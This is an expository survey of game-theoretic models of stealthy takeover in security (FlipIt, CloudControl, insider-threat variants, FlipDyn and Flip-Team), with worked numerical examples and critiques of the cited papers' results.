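When an attack costs 2 and the device obeys high-risk commands, the cloud becomes so attractive to the attacker that *p* rises to 0.38, and the device should stop obeying them. The attacker then loses interest and *p* falls to 0.08, so the device should obey them again. Pawlick (2018), in *Game Theory for Cyber Deception*, calls this the telemarketer cycle.

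The device could end the cycle by refusing high-risk commands whatever the value of *p*. This satisfies the definition of a Gestalt equilibrium, but Pawlick and colleagues discard it because both senders prefer that the device obey high-risk commands, and they assume the senders can bring about that outcome. They did not establish when an equilibrium must exist. *iSTRICT* (2018), a later version with several cloud services and one FlipIt game for each, includes a proof that an equilibrium exists and an algorithm for finding it.

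### Steering a car

Pawlick and colleagues illustrate the game with a car that drives at a constant speed *s* and should stay on a straight line. If *z* is its distance from the line, *h* its heading and *u* the angle of its front wheels, then for small deviations

- dz/dt = s·h + (a·s/b)·u
- dh/dt = (s/b)·u,

where *b* is the distance between the axles and *a* the distance from the rear axle to the centre of gravity. The car's own controller steers back towards the line with u = −(g·z + j·h), where *g* and *j* set how strongly it reacts. A command from the cloud counts as high-risk if it differs from this angle by more than a threshold τ.

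The example is in symbols, but plausible numbers show what the threshold does. Let *g* be 0.1 radians per metre and τ be 2 degrees. A car half a metre left of the line and parallel to it would steer 2.9 degrees to the right. A command to steer 4 degrees to the right is low-risk, while one to steer 5 degrees to the left is high-risk. An attacker who always commands 2 degrees more to one side than the car would choose pulls it off the line until the car's own correction cancels the difference, at a distance of τ/g, or 0.35 metres.

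The threshold therefore limits the damage, but the example doesn't fit the case they solved. In that case, the device gains from obeying low-risk commands even if the attacker sends them, whereas this car would be better off steering itself. It would need a second limit on *p*, above which it ignores the cloud altogether.

CloudControl also takes the device's gains and losses as given, and Pawlick and colleagues did not simulate the car. *iSTRICT* derives the payoffs from the device's physics using optimal control. Pawlick's 2018 talk includes simulations of a car that receives several signals. The car first discards any measurement too far from its own prediction. The game then sets a risk limit beyond which the car should reject even the measurements that pass this check. When attacks became cheaper, one equilibrium had the car trusting the cloud only part of the time, and Pawlick describes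 it as unstable. Nobody tested the scheme on a real car. The car's position also has no effect on when the two sides move, unlike in FlipDyn, a later game about physical processes.

### Insulin pumps and security contracts

*Strategic Trust in Cloud-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with an Application to Glucose Control* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2017) applies the same pair of games to an insulin pump that receives messages from the cloud. The equilibrium sets a risk limit above which the pump should ignore a message.

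The pump was a theoretical example, but seven people used *GlucOS*, an insulin-delivery system built by Venugopalan, Vijavanand and colleagues (2024). It protects them from malicious machine-learning models and faulty pump drivers through built-in checks, formal proofs that critical components are correct, and help from the users. In the trial and in simulations, it kept users safe and improved their glucose control, even under attack. A pump maker would struggle to estimate how often an attacker controls the cloud, and safeguards like these don't require that estimate.

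A device's owner can also influence how well the provider defends the cloud through the design of their contract. In *Security as a Service for Cloud-Enabled Internet of Controlled Things*, Chen and Zhu (2017) model an owner who doesn't know how good the provider's service is. The owner offers a menu of contracts, each designed to be the best choice for one type of provider. The provider then decides how often to re-secure the cloud in a FlipIt game that they call FlipCloud.

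Paying the provider more for each day it controls the cloud lowers its move cost measured in time. Suppose re-securing the cloud costs the provider $500 and the attacker's move cost is 1.5 days of control. If the provider earns $250 for each day it is in control, its move cost k0 is 2 days and it holds the cloud 38 percent of the time in equilibrium. At $500 a day it holds the cloud 67 percent of the time, and at $1,000 a day 83 percent, so the second doubling adds less security than the first. Since break-ins are stealthy, the owner can't pay for control directly and has to link the payment to something visible, such as the quality of the service. Chen and Zhu's contracts are also a theoretical proposal.

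### Break-ins at power-grid control systems

Operators of power grids and factories monitor and control distant equipment through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems. In December 2015, cyberattacks on the SCADA systems of Ukraine's power grid affected about 225,000 customers. In *FlipIt Game Model-Based Defense Strategy Against Cyberattacks on SCADA Systems*, Liu and Wang (2021) adapted FlipIt to such systems by letting each break-in take time and pass through several stages.

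Liu and Wang describe the break-in as a semi-Markov process. The attack moves from stage to stage with fixed probabilities and spends a random time in each. In an ordinary continuous-time Markov process these times must be exponentially distributed, but here they can follow any distribution. The total time until the system is compromised usually has no simple formula, so Liu and Wang simulated the process many times and recorded how long each attack took.

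The main example is SQL injection, in which an intruder enters database commands into a field meant for ordinary text. The attack takes a system from secure to compromised in four stages. An insider who describes the database's structure lets the attacker skip the first two. Skipping them reduced the average time to compromise from 84.2 hours to 52.3.

#### From break-in times to a schedule

The defender re-secures the system at exponentially distributed intervals and commits to the average rate α0. The attacker notices each move after a random delay and then decides whether to attack. If the break-in takes a time T, the chance that the defender doesn't move in the meantime is e^(−α0·T), and an attacker who gets in keeps control for 1/α0 on average. Attacking therefore pays if

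E[e^(−α0·T)] / α0 > k1.

Suppose an attack costs 1 hour of control. If every break-in takes 10 hours, the defender can deter the attacker by re-securing the system every 5.7 hours on average. If an insider shortens the break-in to 6 hours, it has to do so every 4.2 hours. (Liu and Wang's own condition also charges the attacker for rounds in which the defender moves again before the attacker has noticed the previous move. This makes attacks look less profitable than they are, so their drop-out rates are somewhat too low.)

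#### What an insider's help is worth

Liu and Wang consider a volunteer, an insider who only wants money, and a paid insider who also bears a tenth of the loss when the system is compromised. The attacker pays the insider a fixed amount per round, measured in hours of control. The table shows the results for the insider who shares the loss.

| Payment per round | Insider's benefit if it helps (−0.0020 if it refuses) | Attacker's decision | Deal? |
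|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.0045 | Willing to pay | No, the insider refuses |
| 0.3 | −0.0016 | Willing to pay | Yes |
| 0.5 | Higher than if it refuses | Declines, since it earns −0.0004 with help and 0.0009 without | No, the attacker refuses |

Because both benefits change in proportion to the payment, these figures imply that the two can agree only on a payment between about 0.27 and 0.41. If the insider bore 15 percent of the loss instead of 10, the least it would accept would rise to the most the attacker would pay, and there would be no deal. Liu and Wang therefore advise companies to make staff share responsibility for security. Sharing responsibility does not stop volunteers, who do the most damage because the attacker does not have to pay them.

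#### An electricity seller who spies on the grid

In a second example, a company that sells electricity from several generators breaks into the grid operator's system to learn the state of the grid. On a model grid with six nodes, the company can withhold 0.15 megawatts of its 375, which raises the local price from $20.00 to $25.80 per megawatt-hour and its income by about $2,180 an hour. It needs the information because withholding power in other conditions would lose money. The attack goes through the remote-access connection and the firewall to the control centre's network, where the company installs software that reads the traffic. The defender moves by revoking all remote access and authorising users again.

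| Situation | Average time between the defender's moves | Share of time with a possible leak |
|---|---|---|
| No insider, recommended schedule | 9.96 hours | 7 percent |
| Insider helps, recommended schedule | 8.95 hours | 31 percent |
| Insider helps, attacker driven out | 6.83 hours | None |

Liu and Wang's recommended schedule against an attacker with inside help, a move every 8.95 hours, looks wrong. Moving every 6.83 hours would drive the attacker out and prevent a 31 percent loss of control. The extra moves cost more than that only if k0, the cost of a move, is above 8.9 hours, and the 8.95-hour schedule then has a negative benefit, so the defender would do better to give up. A defender who finds the system worth defending at all should therefore drive the attacker out. Liu and Wang looked for the best schedule by setting a derivative to zero, which can miss an optimum at the edge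 of the range.

Even the slower schedules would mean revoking everyone's access more than twice a day, which few control centres would accept. The timings are also illustrative, because Liu and Wang had no data on real attacks against SCADA systems and used hypothetical values in their main case studies.

### Insiders who choose a side

Liu and Wang built on earlier work that made the insider a third player in FlipIt. In *Stealthy attacks meet insider threats*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2015) started with an insider who sells information to the attacker. The defender chooses its strategy first, and the attacker and insider respond. Neither the attacker nor the defender sees the other's moves, so both can play periodically. The insider always harms the defender.

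In Feng and colleagues' 2016 game, an insider can help either side. The attacker notices each reset after a random delay, which the insider can shorten by tipping off the attacker for payment or lengthen by working harder to protect the target. The insider also receives a share ρ of the defender's benefit, and the same ρ limits how much the insider can change the delay. With ρ = 0.3 and a normal average delay of 10 days, the insider can change the average to anything from 7.7 to 14.3 days.

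In one example, an attacker without inside help stayed away as long as the defender's move cost was below 7.6. With help from an insider with ρ = 0.2, the attacker attacked even when that cost was low. An insider with ρ = 0.8 had more to lose and kept the attacker away up to a move cost of 14.2. In another example, with ρ = 0.3, the insider helped the attacker when the defender's move cost was below 8.2, the defender when it was between 8.2 and 10.5, and the attacker again when it was between 10.5 and 11.9. A lower move cost can thus leave the defender worse off, because it may change which side the insider helps.

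A defender that knows about the insider does better because it can choose a move rate that makes the insider want to help. But if it expects help from an insider who doesn't exist, it moves too rarely. Feng and colleagues advise a defender that is unsure to move slightly more often than it would without an insider.

All of these results come from calculated examples, and the exact switching points are unreliable because they are based on the model's mistaken drop-out rate. The model makes this rate depend on the attacker's delay, but the correct rate does not. A tip-off therefore can't make an unprofitable attack profitable. It only gives an attacker who is already attacking more time in control. The advice to move slightly faster than the drop-out rate still makes sense, because moving at exactly that rate leaves the defender no margin for error.

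### When the defender does not know what kind of insider it has

*BG-FlipIn* models a Bayesian game, in which the defender knows only the probability of each type of insider. A malicious insider steals for itself, a corrupt one steals for pay from the attacker, and an inadvertent one leaks information by accident. The earlier game in *Defense for Advanced Persistent Threat with Inadvertent or Malicious Insider Threats* did not include the corrupt type.

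The insider leaks a share *x* of the resource whenever the defender holds it, so control is worth only 1 − x to the defender. This has the same effect as raising its move cost from k0 to k0/(1 − x), and the equilibria follow from those of the periodic game:

- If k0/(1 − x) is below k1, the defender moves at the rate 1/(2·k1) and its benefit is 1 − x − k0/k1.
- Otherwise the defender moves at the rate k1·(1 − x)²/(2·k0²) and its benefit is 0.

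If k0 is 1 day and k1 is 1.5 days, the defender re-secures the system every 3 days when there is no insider. If an insider leaks a fifth of the resource, the defender keeps the same schedule, but the attacker moves every 3.6 days instead of every 4.5, and the defender's benefit falls from 0.33 to 0.13. If the insider leaks two fifths, the defender re-secures only every 3.7 days and its benefit falls to zero. In these equilibria, leaks never lead the defender to re-secure more often.

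#### Why cheaper moves can invite theft

A malicious insider can steal only while the defender is in control. If stealing the whole resource would cost the insider kI per unit of time, the insider profits from theft when the defender is in control for more than a fraction kI of the time. In one example, kI is 0.7, k1 is 1.5 days, and the insider can steal at most 30 percent.

| Defender's move cost k0 | Share that the insider steals | Defender's benefit |
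|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 days | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 days | 11 percent | 0.36 |
| 0.63 days | 30 percent | 0.28 |
| 0.3 days | 30 percent | 0.50 |

Cutting the move cost from 0.9 to 0.63 days harms the defender, because it gains more control, which gives the insider more to steal. Only below 0.45 days do the savings outweigh the theft. The result in *BG-FlipIn* for a malicious insider covers only the first and last rows and gives no equilibrium for costs from 0.63 to 0.9 days. The proof leaves out the case of an indifferent insider as too rare to matter, but the insider is indifferent throughout this range, and steals just enough to bring the defender's share of control down to 0.7.

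When the defender doesn't know the insider's type, the equilibrium depends on how likely a malicious insider is compared with a corrupt one, and not on the probability of an inadvertent insider. The model limits this result by using one leak *x* for all three types, chosen to suit the average of their interests. A real insider knows whether the attacker is paying them, and a corrupt one would always leak as much as possible because their pay exceeds their costs.

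#### A test on rented servers

*BG-FlipIn* is the only one of these insider models tested on real machines. Jiao, Chen and Hong, who devised it, rented three servers from Amazon and used them to estimate the state of a simulated physical process from sensor data. The attacker reversed the sign of the data whenever it controlled the cloud. The insider's type changed between runs, and the researchers compared the Bayesian strategy with strategies for a known type of insider.

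Over 36 runs, the defender's total benefit was between 8.3 and 8.7 with the Bayesian strategy. With the other strategies, it was 5.8 when the assumed type was always right and 5.3 when it was right a quarter of the time. The total estimation error was also 12 to 13 percent lower with the Bayesian strategy.

Surprisingly, the defender did better without knowing the insider's type, because its opponent attacked less often. With k0 = 0.2 and k1 = 1, the defender's rate is 1/(2·k1) = 0.5 under every strategy in the test. The attacker's rate is 0.1 under the Bayesian strategy and up to 0.4 under the others, because the researchers had both players switch strategies together. A real attacker would have no reason to attack less often, since it gains nothing from any rate up to 0.5 when the defender's rate is 0.5. The journal version of *BG-FlipIn*, published in September 2026, adds a third application.

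## What if the thing being fought over is a physical process in motion?

In CloudControl and in Liu and Wang's SCADA study, an hour of control is worth the same no matter when it occurs, which is a poor model of a vehicle or a plant. An attacker can do little with the steering of a parked car, but seizing it just before a bend can cause a crash within a second. The attacker's control also changes the state of the process, so the harm can continue after the defender has taken the system back.

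Suppose a controller is meant to keep the water in a tank at a target level. In each time step, the deviation from the target halves if the defender holds the controller and grows by half if the attacker does. Control engineers often measure harm by the square of the deviation, so 2 cm counts four times as much as 1 cm. The level starts 1 cm off, and the attacker holds the controller for two of the next four steps. If the attacker holds it for the first two steps, the deviation goes to 1.5, 2.25, 1.13 and 0.56 cm, and the harm adds up to 8.9. If the players alternate, starting with the attacker, the deviation goes to 1.5, 0.75, 1.13 and 0.56 cm, and the harm adds up to 4.4. The attacker controls the system half the time in both cases, so FlipIt would score them the same.

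### The rules of FlipDyn

The control engineers Banik and Bopardikar (2022), in *FlipDyn*, rebuilt the game around a process of this kind. Their game lasts a fixed number of steps and keeps track of two things: the physical state *x*, such as the deviation of the water level, and a record of who is in control. Each step runs as follows:

1. Both players see *x* and the record, and each decides whether to move or wait.
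2. If only one player moves, that player has control. If both move, the moves cancel, as in FlipIt.
3. The controller of whoever now has control acts on the process and produces the next *x*.

The defender tries to minimise a total cost. Each step adds the harm g(x) in the current state x, plus k0(x) if the defender moves, minus k1(x) if the attacker moves. The move costs depend on the state because, for example, taking over a car may cost more at high speed than at a standstill. They are measured in the same units as the harm, not in time spent in control.

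The attacker wants the same total to be high, so the game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's loss is the other's gain. FlipIt is not zero-sum, although some later FlipDyn papers describe it that way. In FlipDyn, the attacker's spending counts as a gain for the defender. This doesn't change the defender's choice within a single step, because the defender can't affect what the attacker spends in that step. Over several steps, it rewards the defender for situations in which the attacker will spend a lot, which few real companies would count as a benefit.

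In the 2022 version, each side's controller is fixed in advance, and the players decide only when to take over.

### Working backwards from the last step

Banik and Bopardikar solve the game backward from the last step. After that step, the only remaining cost is the final harm. One step earlier, the players know the cost that follows each outcome, so they can work out their best choices and the expected cost from that step on. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier step, back to the start.

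Write V0′ for the expected future cost if the defender has control after the current step, and V1′ if the attacker has it. Each already includes the state to which that player's controller will take the process. If the defender is in control now, the players face four possible outcomes:

| | Attacker waits | Attacker moves |
|---|---|---|
| Defender waits | V0′ | V1′ − k1 |
| Defender moves | V0′ + k0 | V0′ + k0 − k1 |

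The defender picks a row and the attacker a column. Let D be the gap V1′ − V0′, the extra future cost to the defender of losing control. If D is larger than both move costs, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the defender waits, the attacker should move, and the defender should then move to block the attack. The attacker should then wait to avoid the move cost, which lets the defender wait again.

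The equilibrium is therefore mixed, meaning that both players choose at random with certain probabilities. An attack succeeds only if the defender waits, so it gains D times the chance of that and costs k1. The attacker is indifferent when the defender waits with probability k1/D. Similarly, blocking pays for itself when the attacker moves with probability k0/D. The same reasoning applies when the attacker is in control:

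| In control now | Probability that the defender moves | Probability that the attacker moves |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | 1 − k1/D | k0/D |
| Attacker | k1/D | 1 − k0/D |

The expected costs from the current step onwards are then:

- V0 = g + V0′ + k0 − k0·k1/D
- V1 = g + V1′ − k1 + k0·k1/D

The 2022 paper states that the game never has an equilibrium in fixed choices, but its proof relies on D being larger than both costs. Banik and Bopardikar (2023), in *FlipDyn with Control*, added the other cases:

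| Size of the gap D | Defender in control | Attacker in control |
|---|---|---|
| Above both move costs | Both randomise | Both randomise |
| Above k1 but not k0 | Attacker takes over, defender does not block | Both wait |
| Above k0 but not k1 | Both wait | Defender takes over, attacker does not block |
| Above neither | Both wait | Both wait |

The recursion is exact if the process has finitely many possible states, but it has to cover each of them at every step. A tank or a car has infinitely many, so a practical solution needs a shortcut.

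### Why the state can drop out

The shortcut exists if the state of the process is a single number x, each controller multiplies x by a constant, and all costs are proportional to x². The defender's multiplier is f0 and the attacker's is f1. In the tank, f0 is 0.5 and f1 is 1.5. The harm per step is x², a defender's move costs k0·x², and an attacker's move costs k1·x².

The expected future costs are then also proportional to x², so the recursion needs only two numbers per step, P0 and P1, where V0 = P0·x² and V1 = P1·x². The gap becomes

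D = (f1²·P1′ − f0²·P0′)·x².

When the players divide a move cost by the gap, x² cancels, so the probabilities are the same whether the level is off by 1 mm or 1 m, although the amounts at stake differ by a factor of a million.

Take k0 = 1 and k1 = 0.5, and suppose the harm after the last step is x² whoever is in control. In the last step, D is (2.25 − 0.25)·x² = 2·x². If the defender is in control, the outcomes in multiples of x² are:

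| | Attacker waits | Attacker moves |
|---|---|---|
| Defender waits | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Defender moves | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The defender moves with probability 0.75 and the attacker with probability 0.5. Whatever either player does, the expected result is then 1, and adding the current harm gives P0 = 2. If the attacker is in control, the same calculation gives P1 = 3. These two numbers are all that the previous step needs:

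| Steps left | D, in multiples of x² | Defender in control moves | Attacker moves | Control changes hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 75% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 92% | 16% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 97% | 6% | 0.2% |

The independence from *x* comes from the assumption about move costs. If reinstalling the tank's controller cost 1 and breaking into it cost 0.5 at any water level, the players' moves in the last step would depend on the level. Within 0.5 cm of the target, neither player would move, because too little harm could follow. Between 0.5 and 0.7 cm, the attacker would move and the defender would not. At 2 cm from the target, the defender would move with probability 94 percent and the attacker with probability 12.5 percent. Fixed costs seem more realistic for most break-ins and reinstallations, so a real defender should probably guard a process more closely when it is far from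 its target.

With more than one dimension, such as a car's distance from the line and its heading, the ratio of a move cost to the gap usually depends on the relative sizes of the two. Doubling both leaves the ratio unchanged, but a car that is off the line may need different probabilities from one that points the wrong way. The future cost then no longer has a simple quadratic formula, so Banik and Bopardikar use approximations.

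### The player in control usually keeps it

In FlipIt, a move made while already in control is called a flop, and the rule for simultaneous moves hardly matters. In FlipDyn, that rule is the only reason for a defender to move while in control, because the move cancels any attack made in the same step.

The player who holds the process has the advantage. With three steps left, a defender who has lost the tank tries to regain it with only 3 percent probability, because the attacker moves with 94 percent probability and would cancel the attempt. This effect grows stronger the more the process can still deteriorate, so over a long game the player who starts in control of an unstable process almost always keeps it. In their numerical study, Banik and Bopardikar assume that the defender starts in control, on the grounds that a system's designer would normally have control at first.

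When both players randomise, control changes hands with probability k0·k1/D², whichever player has it. Suppose an attacker who controls the tank only slows the recovery, so that the deviation falls by 10 percent per step instead of 50. Far from the end of the game, D settles at about 2.4·x². While the defender is in control, the defender moves in 79 percent of steps and the attacker in 41 percent, and control changes hands in 9 percent. Because control is equally likely to pass in either direction, each player holds the tank half of the time in the long run, whatever the move costs are. In FlipIt's equilibrium, by contrast, the player with cheaper moves holds the resource for longer.

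#### The 2022 simulations

Banik and Bopardikar compared a process that settles on its own with one that does not. Their attacker sends no commands and only keeps the defender's controller from acting. The deviation then shrinks by 1 percent per step in the first process and grows by 10 percent per step in the second. Over 50 steps, the future costs in the first case levelled off and the players' probabilities became constant. In the second, the future cost of an attacker in control kept growing. When the defender was in control, the defender almost always moved and the attacker almost never did, as in the tank.

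They found the same pattern in a process with a position and a speed when they averaged 500 simulated games of 100 steps. When they handed control to the attacker at step 10, it drifted back towards the defender on average, and faster when the attacker's moves cost less than the defender's. In one dimension, control could drift back only to even odds, because the chances of losing and regaining it would be equal.

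### When the players also choose how to steer

*FlipDyn with Control* drops the assumption that the controllers are fixed. At each step, the player in control also chooses an input, such as how far to open a valve. The defender incurs a cost of M·u² for an input *u*, and the attacker incurs a cost of N·w² for an input *w*.

The defender's problem has a simple solution in one dimension. Suppose the level would go from *x* to E·x without any input, and the defender's input adds B·u. The best input is

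u = −(1 − η²)·B·E·P0′·x / ((1 − η²)·B²·P0′ + M),

where η² is k0·k1/D², with the gap again in multiples of x². Banik and Bopardikar introduce η as a technical parameter, but η² is exactly the probability that control changes hands in the current step. If it is zero, the formula is the standard one for a controller that nobody threatens. If the defender is certain to lose control, the best input is zero, because it would pay for a command that never reaches the process.

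A defender should therefore steer more gently when it is more likely to lose control. If B, E, M and P0′ are all 1, a controller with no risk of losing control should remove 50 percent of the deviation. It should remove 47 percent if the risk is 12.5 percent, and 33 percent if the risk is 50 percent.

The attacker's formula has the same form, but it works only if N, the penalty on the attacker's inputs, is large enough. If N is too low, the harm gained by pushing harder always exceeds the penalty, so the attacker would want to push without limit. In a 20-step example, for both players to randomise throughout, N had to be at least 0.39 when the deviation shrank by 15 percent per step on its own, and at least 2.17 when it stayed constant without control. In real plants, the physical limits of valves and motors would restrict the attacker, but the model has no such limits.

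The example also shows an effect that cannot occur in FlipIt, because its game never ends. When the harm per step was the same whoever was in control, both players stopped making moves near the end of the game, since a takeover no longer had time to repay its cost. A takeover attempt was more likely for the process that did not settle on its own. In a two-dimensional example, exact solutions of the required kind rarely exist, so Banik and Bopardikar calculated bounds on the future costs and used them to approximate the players' strategies.

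### From two holders to a network of situations

Banik, Bopardikar and Hovakimyan (2024), in *FlipDyn in Graphs*, replaced the two-valued record with a position on a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. Each node has its own harm and its own effect on the process. In each step, both players choose to stay or to move to a linked node. If only one of them chooses to move, the game goes to that player's node. If they choose different new nodes, it stays where it is. (If both choose the same new node, the paper's formulas move the game there, while its text says that nothing changes.)

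At a node with five options, the players face a 5×5 table of outcomes instead of a 2×2 one. Linear programming finds the equilibrium of each table, and the rest of the recursion works as before. For a process with one dimension and quadratic costs, the probabilities again do not depend on the state.

The paper gives explicit formulas for a chain of nodes where the attacker can only push up and the defender can only push down. With two nodes, this is the original FlipDyn. A longer chain could represent the stages of a break-in like the one in Liu and Wang's SCADA study.

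Suppose an intruder is at the middle of three stages with one step left in the game. The final harm will be 1 at the lowest stage, 2 at the middle and 4 at the top, and a push costs either player 0.5. Each player does better by pushing, whatever the other does, so both push and the intruder stays at the middle stage. The zero-sum score adds the defender's cost to the harm and subtracts the attacker's, giving 2 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, the same as if both had waited. In FlipIt, the cancelled pushes would lower both players' benefits.

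The graph also differs from the networks in FlipThem because the game is at only one node at a time. It can represent an intruder's progress through a system, but not an intruder who holds several machines at once.

Neither of the paper's numerical examples is about computer security. One treats an epidemic as a game between a government and a disease, with nodes for susceptible, infected, recovered and deceased. From the infected node, the government player always tried to move to recovered or susceptible, while the disease player mostly tried to move to deceased. In the other, an investor pushes a stock market between rising, falling and stagnant phases. The examples show that the method can be computed, but not that it describes attackers.

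### Flip-Team: when both sides want the same outcome

Two papers from August 2026 use the same recursion without an attacker. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models a human and an autonomous controller who share a vehicle and the goal of keeping total cost low. They have to decide who should drive and when to switch.

The rules favour the human. If the human is driving, the machine takes over only if both agree. If the machine is driving, the two can agree to hand control to the human, or the human can try to override the machine, which succeeds with probability *p*. A takeover action costs *h* for the human, who has to redirect their attention, and *a* for the machine.

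Since the two share a goal, neither has a reason to randomise. They simply choose the cheapest option. Let D be the future cost that they would save by having the human drive. When the machine is driving, the net savings are:

- 0 if the machine continues
- p·D − h if the human overrides it
- D − h − a if they agree on a handover

Overriding can be the best option only if *p* is at least *h*/(*h* + *a*). Suppose *h* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.2, which makes this threshold 0.6. If overrides succeed 80 percent of the time (*p* = 0.8), the machine should continue while *D* is below 0.375, the human should override it when *D* is between 0.375 and 1, and they should agree on a handover when *D* is larger. If overrides succeed only 30 percent of the time (*p* = 0.3), the human should never try one, and they should agree on a handover when *D* is above 0.5.

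The paper's rule sets that last limit at a/(1 − p), or 0.29, because its proof omits the comparison between a handover and letting the machine continue. When D is 0.4, a team following the rule would lose 0.5 to avoid losing 0.4. The error affects only cases where *p* is below the threshold.

A second paper, *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), derives the threshold but defines *p* differently, as how inclined the human is to step in. A system could estimate this from how often its operator has intervened before. However, the formulas count *h* against the team even when the human doesn't step in, which fits a failed override better than an operator who never tried.

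The first paper simulates a car that travels at 15 metres per second and has to stay in its lane, with a human who corrects errors more forcefully than the machine. The second simulates a small drone that descends to a target height over 3 seconds, while the human's inclination to intervene changes from 0.3 to 0.7 and then to 0.4. The results for the car are worst-case costs relative to the size of the initial error, and those for the drone are averages over 1,000 flights.

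| Who is in control | Car | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Always the machine | 270.2 | 45.6 |
| Always the human | 222.5 | 43.2 |
| Simple switching rule | 230.2 (switch every 10 steps) | 55.3 (human takes over when the error is large) |
| Flip-Team | 219.8 | 40.5 |

Flip-Team cut the car's cost by 19 percent relative to the machine alone, but by only 1 percent relative to the human alone. The car study didn't test overrides, because its *p* of 0.6 was below the threshold of 0.67. In a separate one-dimensional example, overriding became worthwhile at a *p* of about 0.68, and at 0.9 it was the best choice in 32 of 40 steps.

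For the drone, Flip-Team's cost was 6 percent below the human's and 11 percent below the machine's. The paper's conclusion gives savings of 35 and 47 percent, but its results contradict those figures. The simple switching rule did worse than either the human or the machine alone because it did not account for the cost of switching. Both studies modelled the human with a set of formulas, so the results are weak evidence of how people would behave.

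### Neither player has to guess who is in control

FlipDyn takes its name and its idea of repeated takeovers from FlipIt, but it leaves out stealth. Both players know the state of the process and who is in control before every decision. Banik and Bopardikar acknowledge this in 2022 and leave the case where a player has to infer control from measurements for future work. Their 2023 paper presents the signal that reveals who is in control as an advantage over earlier work on covert attacks, and again postpones the case where control must be inferred. *FlipDyn in Graphs* describes stealthy takeovers in its introduction, but its players still know the current node when they choose their moves.

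In the tank, this would be easy to find out. If the level goes from 1 cm off to 1.5 cm off, the attacker must have had control, because the defender's controller would have brought it to 0.5 cm off. Real processes are less clear, because random disturbances also move them and an attacker may falsify the sensor readings, as in the *BG-FlipIn* experiment.

The last step of the tank game can be solved for a defender who sees the water level but not the record, while the attacker sees both. If the defender thinks it probably still has control, it should move with probability 75 percent. If it thinks it has probably lost control, it should move with probability 25 percent. These are the probabilities a fully informed defender would use in the two cases. Not knowing raises the defender's expected cost most when both cases are equally likely, from 2.5·x² to 2.75·x².

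FlipIt gives the opposite advice. In FlipIt, a defender who has lost control always regains it by moving, so the defender gains more from a move when an intruder is more likely to be inside. In FlipDyn, an attacker who moves in the same step can cancel the defender's attempt, so it is pointless to challenge an attacker who is likely to be guarding the system. FlipIt's assumption seems closer to what happens when staff wipe and reinstall a machine, since even an intruder who is active at that moment loses access. FlipDyn fits better where both sides send commands to the same device and the one in control can block the other.

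## Can a defender learn when to re-secure without knowing the attacker?

FlipIt's recommended schedules all depend on the attacker's move cost k1 and on what the attacker can see. A company can estimate its own costs from its accounts, but it rarely knows what a break-in costs the attacker or whether the attacker can read its logs, so it may have to learn a schedule from experience.

A defender can learn when to re-secure a system without knowing the attacker beforehand, but only if its own moves give it some feedback about the attacker. Learning methods for FlipIt therefore assume that the defender finds something out when it acts. For example, before reinstalling a server, staff might examine its old disk and work out when an intruder got in.

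### Learning from what each reset reveals

The game in *When to Reset Your Keys* is similar to the one by Laszka and colleagues. The attacker sees every reset and immediately starts a new attack, which takes a random time *a*. The defender does not know the distribution of these times, only that it stays the same. At each reset, the defender learns whether the last attack succeeded and, if so, when.

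If the defender resets at intervals of δ0, its average loss per unit of time is

(k0 + E[max(δ0 − a, 0)]) / δ0,

which is 1 minus its benefit. The best interval makes this as small as possible, but the defender can't calculate it without the distribution of *a*.

Learning when to re-secure a system is a bandit problem, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide the coins between trying them all and playing the one that has paid best so far. The defender chooses among intervals between re-securing moves in the same way, but trying one interval can also reveal how others would have turned out.

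Suppose a reset costs 1 day and the defender is considering intervals of 3, 6 and 9 days. The defender uses the 9-day interval four times. Three attacks succeed, after 2, 5 and 7 days, and the fourth has not succeeded by day 9.

| Interval | Days of control lost in the four rounds | Average loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.42 |
| 6 days | 4, 1, 0, 0 | 0.38 |
| 9 days | 7, 4, 2, 0 | 0.47 |

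Resetting every 6 days looks best, although the defender never tried it. Results from short intervals can't be used to judge longer ones in the same way, because a defender who resets every 3 days never finds out whether an attack would have succeeded on day 5.

The learning algorithm uses this asymmetry:

1. Use the longest remaining interval for a set number of rounds.
2. Estimate the loss for every remaining interval from the attack times seen so far.
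3. Discard the intervals that look worse than the best one by more than a safety margin.
4. Repeat with a smaller margin, which takes roughly four times as many rounds, until one interval is left.

The number of rounds before the first discard is

2·(1 + δmax/δmin)²·ln(T·(K + 1)),

where K is the number of intervals, δmax and δmin are the longest and shortest of them, and T is the number of rounds the defender expects to play. With 19 intervals from 1 to 10 days and 10,000 rounds, this comes to 2,954 rounds of 10 days each, or 81 years. The owner of a single server can't wait that long. The method is meant for large online services, which can pool the evidence from many accounts that face similar attacks. With 3,000 such accounts, the first 10 days would be enough.

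#### How much the learning costs

The usual measure of a bandit algorithm is its regret, the extra loss compared with using the best interval from the start. For K intervals, the expected regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to log(T·(K + 1)) + K. Playing ten times as many rounds therefore adds a fixed amount to this limit, and the extra loss per round shrinks towards zero. In an older bandit method that ignores what one interval reveals about others, the part of the regret that grows with T is also proportional to K.

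If the defender may choose any interval within a range, the algorithm divides the range into about T^(1/3) equal parts, where T is the number of rounds, and treats the end of each part as one option. Regret grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3), provided a small change in the interval changes the loss only slightly. With a thousand times as many rounds, the bound on regret per round falls by a factor of ten.

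In simulations with 19 intervals, the algorithm had much lower long-run regret than the older method. A variant that discarded intervals sooner had even lower regret, although nobody has proved an upper bound on it.

#### An attacker who misleads the defender

These guarantees hold only if attack times keep following the same distribution. The algorithm never returns to an interval it has discarded, which an attacker could exploit. Suppose every attack takes 10 days while the defender is learning, and each reset counts as 1 lost day of control. The defender settles on its longest interval, 10 days, for a benefit of 0.9. If the attacker then starts breaking in after 2 days, the benefit falls to 0.1, although resetting every 2 days would still give 0.5.

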